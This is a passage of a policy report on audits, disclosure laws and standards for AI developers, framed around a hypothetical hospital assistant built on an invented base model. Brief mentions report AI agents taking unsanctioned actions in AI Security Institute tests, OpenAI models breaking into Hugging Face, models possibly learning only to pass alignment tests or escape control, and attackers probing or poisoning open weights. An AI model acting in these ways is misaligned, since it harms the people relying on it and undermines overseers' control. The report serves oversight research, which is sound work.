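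METR accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. Limited ability supports that conclusion only until Anthropic builds a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic will then have to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found lacking. The remark about monitoring shows what access to documents can add, since someone who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

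A second review followed on 5 November, this time with extensive non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so the sharper finding may be unrelated to the greater access.

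Such reviews can change what a developer publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, along with the original so that readers could compare them.

### The audit duty in Illinois

METR's reviews are voluntary. Illinois is the first US state to require an outside check, through the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for audits as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

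Cooley (2026) explains that a large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. If Base-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it needed about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/140 of the threshold. These audits will therefore not help the hospital unless the maker of Base-8B also builds much larger models.

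The developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. According to Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also regulates the auditor's access and how long audit results must be kept.

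No detailed standard for such an audit exists yet, so the auditor has to find criteria to test against. The easiest to start with are the developer's duties under the Act. The developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days with a justification. An auditor can check all of this from dated documents.

The auditor can next check whether the developer follows its own framework. Suppose the framework promises that a safety team will review every new model before staff use it. The auditor can list the year's 60 internal releases and ask for the reviews. If the team skipped three and the auditor checks only 20 releases at random, the auditor has a 29% chance of missing all three, so checking all 60 would probably be worth the effort.

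However, auditing a developer against its own framework gives it a reason to write vague rules, because a developer that promises only "appropriate" testing can hardly fail. MS Law Group, which described the bill before it became law, expected auditors to look for material gaps as well. That would help if auditors agreed on what counts as a material gap. They could take criteria from the Network's guidance on testing, the EU's code of practice or an ISO standard, and name the criteria in the published summary.

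Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Training may have taught models only to do well on the alignment tests. I think this objection doesn't apply to audits of procedures. An auditor can establish whether a review took place without knowing whether it was any good, but a clean audit then means only that the developer followed its process.

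Auditing only once a year is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release three models between audits, so the auditor's findings about any one model would soon be out of date.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. It requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

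The hospital's vendor would hire a certification body, since ISO doesn't certify anyone. The body's auditors first read the vendor's documents, then check that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls for things like data quality and suppliers, and the vendor may leave some out if it explains why.

The standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose the letter model gets 15% of prescriptions wrong. The vendor could still earn a certificate if it had identified the problem, decided that having a doctor approve every letter made the risk acceptable, and put someone in charge of tracking the errors. The certification body judges whether the vendor manages the risk systematically, and it doesn't have to test the model.

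A well-organized vendor is still worth having because it is more likely to know whom to call when a dataset turns out to be faulty. The hospital should ask to see the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one office or product, and the list of controls the vendor left out.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer picks its auditor. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client, while one who finds little will probably be rehired the next year. Competing auditors can therefore win business by being lenient, and after a few years the audit may become a formality even if nobody lies outright. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, raise a similar concern about private companies that evaluate language models, and note that evaluations can be biased even when the evaluators act in good faith.

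The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, giving the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and creating a public board to inspect auditors.

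Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

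The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also concerned a quantity that a second inspector could remeasure. An AI auditor's opinion that safeguards are adequate can't be checked that way, so a lenient opinion would be harder to expose.

METR has already faced this criticism. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it, and quotes METR's admission that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But a month later METR publicly called Anthropic's report inadequate, which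 is hard to reconcile with the charge that it can't be a meaningful check at all, even though it couldn't make Anthropic act on the finding.

Some remedies have precedents elsewhere. Cooley compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform, and bars it from selling that platform related services for a year before and after the audit. Illinois could go further and assign auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

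Public bodies could also do more of the checking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should carry out its frontier AI law, SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the report argues that government bodies should be able to verify the companies' claims. It calls on California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

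Confirming developers' claims requires qualified people who don't work for the developers, and such people are scarce. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI.

The hospital has an easier job because its question is narrow and it is the customer. Its contract can let it choose the auditor, require the vendor to pay the auditor a fixed fee whatever the result, and allow the auditor to inspect the training folders at a week's notice. The hospital could also pay a second auditor to repeat the inspection occasionally.

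## Meeting the legal duties to disclose

The hospital can write inspection rights into its contract with the vendor, but it has no contract with the maker of Base-8B, the invented open-weight model that its assistant is built on. What it learns about that model depends largely on what developers must disclose by law, and to whom. Depending on the law, they must inform the public, a regulator or the customer who builds on the component. The table lists the main duties in roughly that order.

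| Law | Who must comply | What they disclose | To whom | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | Makers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Public | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use | Summary of training data | Public | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
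| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Safety framework, model reports; serious incidents | Public; the state | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; serious incidents | Public; the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Makers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Technical documentation; a shorter version | Regulators on request; customers who build on the model | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
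| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited flaws and severe incidents; SBOM | Authorities | 11 September 2026; 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| US medical device law, section 524B | Makers of "cyber devices" | SBOM | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | March 2023 | FDA may refuse the application |
| US federal procurement policy | Software suppliers, if an agency asks | SBOM or other evidence | The agency | January 2026 | Loss of the sale |
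| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of generative and high-impact AI | Notice that AI is in use; explanations | Users | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

For large companies, the EU limit is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act applies its disclosure rules to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Base-8B took about 7 × 10²³ by the earlier estimate, so it counts. In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the maker to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what it trained the model on. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August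 2027 to comply.

The maker fills in a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the maker describes the kinds of source it used, names the largest public datasets and lists the web domains it scraped most, normally the top 10% by volume. The hospital would learn more from this than from the phrase "publicly available data". But the hospital still couldn't rule out that Base-8B had learned from stolen medical records, because a small site hosting them probably wouldn't make the list.

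California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires a similar summary for generative AI released since 2022. The summary must cover twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal or copyrighted data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The developer may give the number of data points as a range. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement probably depends on California's general rules against unfair business practices.

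SB 53 covers how companies manage danger. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, using the same revenue and computation thresholds as in Illinois. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses, summarises the risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, since lawmakers otherwise have to choose between acting on too little evidence and acting too late.

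New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers, as The Paypers reported in November. Illinois also requires the yearly audit described earlier.

### What regulators can demand

Makers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture and size, how the maker trained and tested it, and the evaluation results.

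A maker can use the *Model Documentation Form* in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The form has a column for each recipient, as these items show.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
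| Names of the models it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash, or web address if hosted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Kinds of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the maker obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

Regulators receive the columns of the documentation meant for them only if they ask. The AI Office must state the purpose of each request and may ask only for what it strictly needs. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

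The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 53. Enforcement began on 2 August. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company can also be fined for ignoring a request or negligently giving a misleading answer, under the rule quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

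The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler takes them as a sign that the Office expects model makers to have their documentation ready. Mätzler represents such companies and had found the Office "very cooperative" until then.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Politicians had complained about how little the EU knew. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

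Asking questions only helps if the answers are true. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their criticism seems fair, although the AI Office can start checking by using its power to inspect models directly.

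The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU law that requires a component list, known as a software bill of materials (SBOM). It covers most software sold in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must have an SBOM in a common machine-readable format and show it to authorities on a reasoned request, but they don't have to publish it (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). The act doesn't prescribe a specific format, but Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends CycloneDX 1.6 or later, or SPDX 3.0.1 or later.

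The law only requires the list to cover top-level dependencies, the packages a product uses directly. For the OpenAI library that Zhou and colleagues tested, such a list would omit more than half of the packages. Trent adds that AI coding tools sometimes copy a flawed function from an old library straight into a product, and a list of packages won't show it.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident has had 24 hours to send a first warning. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects authorities to consult the Commission's non-binding July guidance, which runs to more than 80 pages. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty extends to products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products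 for flaws, but the 24-hour limit gives it a good reason to make an SBOM before the law requires one.

Morgan Lewis explains that makers of "cyber devices", broadly medical devices with software and an internet connection, must include an SBOM when they apply to sell a device in the United States, and that the FDA may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient.

For frontier models, states have gone further than the federal government. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

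At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders couldn't tell what the companies were handing over.

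On 4 December, Congress had three broader proposals before it, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as Transformer explained in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would depend less on documents. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

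### What customers can expect

The AI Act entitles a company that builds on a general-purpose model to a description of that model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, the versions of related software, the maximum size of inputs, the licence, and the type and provenance of the training data. Makers that signed the code must also answer reasonable follow-up questions within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Since August, customers have been able to report a maker to the AI Office if they think its documentation is inadequate.

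Makers of many open-weight models do not have to give documentation to regulators or customers. This exemption applies if the maker uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Exempt makers must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

The law will give customers more if they build a high-risk system, such as certain AI medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. From those dates, the builder and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Under the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital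 Omnibus on AI* (2026), breaching this duty can lead to a fine.

Free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from the written agreement. Read literally, this rule would require the maker of an open-weight model to have an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system with it. It's hard to see how that would work for a model with thousands of users the maker has never met.

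The US government, a large customer, has relaxed its demands. Morgan Lewis reports that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew two memos that had required agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers. Under the replacement, M-26-05, each agency decides what evidence it needs based on the risk. The 2021 executive order on SBOMs is still in effect, but a supplier may now need an SBOM for one agency and not for another.

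South Korea's AI Basic Act gives rights to users. Providers must tell them in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. Providers of high-impact AI, which includes some medical uses, must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the duties have applied throughout 2026 with little immediate risk of fines.

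### Component lists and descriptions

Most of these laws require a description, which a company could write without making any inventory. An AIBOM would help with some of them.

| Duty | What the law requires | Would an AIBOM meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act; FDA rule | Component list | Yes, if it includes the full SBOM |
| US federal contracts | Depends on the agency | Yes, if the agency asks for an SBOM |
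| AI Act, documentation for customers | Description | Mostly; the maker would add instructions for integrating the model and its rules on acceptable use |
| AI Act, documentation for regulators | Detailed description | Partly; it would lack the reasons for design choices and the energy used |
| EU and California training summaries | Public description | It could supply many of the facts |
| SB 53 and RAISE frameworks | Description of the company's procedures | No |
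| South Korea's explanations | Notice and explanation | Only for the overview of training data |

None of these laws requires an AIBOM as such. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so a vendor could plausibly comply by listing its serving library and leaving out the weights and the letters.

An AIBOM could still save a company from collecting the same facts several times. Morgan Lewis notes that the G7 elements overlap with what makers of high-risk systems must document under the AI Act. A company could keep one detailed record and draw each document from it, which would also make the documents less likely to contradict each other.

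### What the vendor and the maker of Base-8B owe

Suppose the vendor sells its assistant in the EU and California. It needs to know whether fine-tuning made it the maker of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the 40,000 letters average 500 tokens each, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on them for two passes takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A third of the computation used to train Base-8B is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, more than 100,000 times as much. The vendor is therefore a customer under these rules and does not have to provide a training summary for the letters.

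Its other duties depend on what the assistant does. A program that only turns a doctor's notes into a letter probably isn't a medical device, while one that suggests doses probably is.

| | Drafts letters only | Also suggests doses |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act: incident reports now, SBOM from December 2027 | Medical device law instead; probably high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 |
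| US | No SBOM duty unless a federal agency asks | SBOM for the FDA if it qualifies as a cyber device |

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because they have their own EU rules, whereas the American SBOM duty covers only medical devices. The same assistant could therefore need an SBOM by law in one market but not the other, so a vendor that plans to sell in both should make one.

The vendor must already warn the EU authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the assistant's serving library. The AI Act also requires the vendor to mark AI-written text in a form that software can detect. For systems on sale before August, the deadline is 2 December 2026. In California, AB 2013 covers developers who fine-tune a model, but it doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so the vendor probably doesn't have to post a summary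 of its letters if only doctors use the assistant.

If Base-8B has a true open-source licence, its maker is exempt from answering the vendor's 4 September question about training data, but must still publish the EU summary, by August 2027 at the latest if the model is an older one. If the licence forbids some uses, the exemption doesn't apply, and a maker that had signed the code would normally have had to answer by 18 September.

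The form gives customers only tick boxes for the kinds of data source, such as web crawling or user data, and a general account of how the maker cleaned the data. The vendor could then replace "unknown" in its record with only slightly better information. The maker probably has to publish a summary in California too, with more detail about who owned the data.

SB 53's main duties and the RAISE Act don't reach the maker unless it also trains far larger models.

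### Trade secrets and attackers

One serious objection companies have to disclosure is that competitors will copy them. The standard methods for training a language model are public, but finding the exact mixture of data and order of training stages can take months of expensive experiments. A rival who read these details in a public document could skip the experiments. xAI made this argument in court in December 2025, when it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013.

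The other objection is that a component list helps attackers. If the vendor had published its SBOM, anyone could have seen in February that the assistant ran a vulnerable version of vLLM. For ordinary code, this risk is smaller than it seems, because attackers can try an exploit on every server they find. A hospital without the list has to call its suppliers to find out whether it is affected.

The risk is greater for models. An attacker who knows that the assistant derives from Base-8B can download the same weights and search for malicious prompts in private, with unlimited attempts. Some of those prompts may well work on the letter model too. But when someone discovers that the base model was poisoned, its name is also the information the hospital most needs.

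The Commerce Department responded to such concerns when it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. According to Morgan Lewis, the department first proposed requiring companies to file a bill of materials every year. After companies commented on how sensitive the information was, it instead required them to certify that they had checked their supply chains and to provide the documents on request.

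Like that compromise, the usual reply to both objections is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. The EU's form sets the recipients for each item, and officials who receive the information must keep it confidential. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish under SB 53, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The state also exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

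Tiered disclosure addresses most of the secrecy objection, but readers without access have to trust those who have it. Regulators' files can also leak. The EU reduces that risk by leaving documents with the maker until the AI Office asks for them. As a result, no regulator can search every company's records as soon as a dataset is found to be poisoned. Only customers who already hold the records can search them that quickly, so the case for giving customers a detailed copy is stronger than the case for publishing one.

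The EU's form puts the hash of a model's files in the wrong tier, where regulators receive it but the companies that build on the model do not. Withholding the hash protects no secret, because nobody can work out the weights from it and anyone who has the files can compute it. The vendor needs the maker's own hash to check that it downloaded the genuine Base-8B.

The vendor could publish a page on the assistant's intended uses, known limits and kinds of training data. It could give the hospital the full record under a confidentiality clause that allows staff to load the record into their scanner. The letters would stay with the vendor, and only an auditor could inspect them there. If the vendor refused to share even a confidential list, the hospital could ask it to promise an answer within 24 hours whenever the hospital asks if the assistant depends on a specific package, model revision or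 dataset.

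## Getting countries and standards bodies to agree on a method

The hospital's vendor already faces different disclosure rules in the EU and California. If every country where it sells also required its own test of the letter model, the vendor would pay for similar work several times, and hospitals in different countries still couldn't compare the results. Several international bodies are trying to agree on common methods, but few can require anyone to use them.

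### Who writes the methods, and what force they have

| Body | Who decides | What it produces | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Heads of national cybersecurity agencies | Guidance, including the AIBOM elements | Voluntary |
| The Network | Government institutes from nine countries and the EU | Guidance on testing; joint exercises | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Tests of frontier models, research, best practice | Can't compel companies |
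| US centre at NIST | US Commerce Department | Tests, voluntary standards and agreements | Can't compel companies |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, one vote each | International standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| CEN and CENELEC | European countries' standards bodies | European standards, some at the EU's request | Voluntary, but following one can count as complying with the law |
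| Ecma, OWASP, Linux Foundation | Member companies and open-source contributors | Formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| OECD | Member governments | Principles; a questionnaire for developers | Voluntary |
| United Nations | Member states | Expert advice, resolutions, treaties | Mostly advisory; treaties bind the states that ratify them |

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models by testing them before release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company that disliked AISI’s findings could stop cooperating.

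The American centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name since 2023. It also works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Other countries may reasonably wonder whether a method it proposes is best overall or only for American companies.

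The OECD's questionnaire grew out of a G7 process that began in Hiroshima in 2023. Developers use it to describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. One question in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is whether the developer uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. One company answered only "yes", so a buyer can't tell which incidents the company studied or whether it changed anything.

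The UN has the widest membership but has mostly given advice. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the UN's scientific advisory board, warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks. The Security Council could impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China each have a veto.

### How guidance gains legal weight

A method usually gains force in stages. First, an expert group publishes voluntary guidance. A standards body then turns the guidance into precise requirements, on which its members comment and vote. Finally, a law, regulator or contract refers to the standard, which makes ignoring it expensive.

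For ISO, consensus doesn't require unanimity, only that no important party keeps opposing a substantial point. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Ecma, an industry body, is usually faster, and it can submit its finished standards to ISO/IEC for a shortened approval process.

Some of the identifiers in the vendor's record have already moved from open-source projects to standards bodies. The Software Hash Identifier became an ISO/IEC standard in April 2025, and the package URL became an Ecma standard that December. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cites both in its list of elements, so agencies with no power to set standards are still steering companies towards these two.

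Other countries have come to support the list of minimum elements for ordinary software by helping to write it. One US agency wrote the 2021 version, but agencies from countries such as the Czech Republic, India and Japan joined CISA in writing this July's version. That makes it harder for a supplier to dismiss the list as peculiar to the US, although it is still guidance.

EU law gives standards the most direct legal effect. The European Commission can request a standard to support a law and list the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is listed, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure elsewhere, because member countries should base technical regulations on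 international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

A lawyer may use even voluntary guidance in court to show what a careful company would have done, but a requirement in the hospital's own contract would be much easier to enforce.

### Seven countries reach consensus

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group dates from 2024, when Italy held the G7 presidency. It endorsed the concept paper on AI bills of materials at a meeting in Ottawa in May 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports that the members also saw a need to consider similar work elsewhere to avoid duplicating it.

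Experts from the agencies then worked out the details in online and hybrid meetings between August 2025 and February 2026. Italy's cybersecurity agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security led the work and, according to ANSSI's *G7* (2026), negotiated the text, first under Canada's presidency and then under France's. The working group calls this a "year-long" effort, which is roughly right counting from the publication of the concept paper in June 2025.

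The group decided by consensus in seven months, which is quick for seven countries and the European Commission. The agencies already knew each other, and they weren't creating obligations, so a government that disliked an element could accept it without changing its laws. The need for consensus probably also explains why the list has no element for autonomy. ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops, and a short voluntary list is fairly easy to revise.

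### A European standard misses its deadline

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed the deadline of 30 April 2025.

The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, on 30 October 2025. That was 29 months after the request and only nine months before the duties it supports were due to begin. The EU later postponed those duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

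Europe could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because that standard lets each organisation decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights, and lists what a developer's quality system must contain. Companies, governments and campaigners all have reason to argue over the wording of Europe's own standard, because a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, whereas the G7 agencies had no such stakes.

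In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed that they could publish some delayed drafts after a favourable vote at the consultation stage, without the usual final vote. This could save months, but it removes a last opportunity to object.

### The Network drops "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator.

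According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the Network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, said the focus would be on helping partners develop rigorous, practical tests.

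A sceptic could also read the removal of "safety" from the Network's name as a concession to keep the United States as a member. The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that bias had disappeared from the institute's remit. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained at the time that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

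Both readings seem partly right. The Network's first three joint exercises, all before the change, were about how to measure models, so its work changed less than its name. But a group that only measures can avoid the question of what counts as safe. Ten governments with different laws can agree on how to count wrong doses in the letter model's drafts, but would find it much harder to agree on how many are too many. They didn't try to settle that in the guidance they published in July.

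### The proposals of autumn 2026

AI companies began asking for common standards before the autumn. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum led by the United States. He cited aviation safety, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In a July essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a narrower plan for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The essay led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to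 create an AI standards body* (2026).

FINRA works partly because the law requires almost all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and partly because a federal agency supervises it. The comparison with FINRA leaves out both conditions. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as it got a bad result.

**OpenAI, 21 September.** In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company called on the United States to lead the development of global standards for frontier models, including AI systems that help build their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, explains that the work would run through the American centre at NIST and national industry bodies, and build on the institutes in other countries. The proposal covers three kinds of measurement:

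- how far AI has progressed towards improving itself, and how much autonomous research takes place inside a company
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Governments would decide whether to put them into law, and the September proposal wouldn't bind OpenAI unless one did. Twelve days earlier, Lehane (2026) had said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory safety rules in the United States. The two positions are compatible, since an international group could define a measurement and Congress could require companies to use it.

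A common way to measure incidents would be useful even without a law. AISI counted 10 runs with unsanctioned actions in its July cybersecurity test. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in what appear to be the same tests. Both figures could be right, because an agent can act more than once in a run, but a regulator comparing two companies needs both companies to count the same thing. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*) that the standards should cover incidents in tests as well as in the real world.

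On 22 September, the British prime minister told the UN General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI set out its part on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to develop practices for risks that now emerge while companies are still building a model, before outsiders can use it. AISI wrote that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, but that the resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

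In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The legislation would apply to the US, but it would increase demand for an agreed method, because a law that requires testing has to specify which tests count or name an agency to decide.

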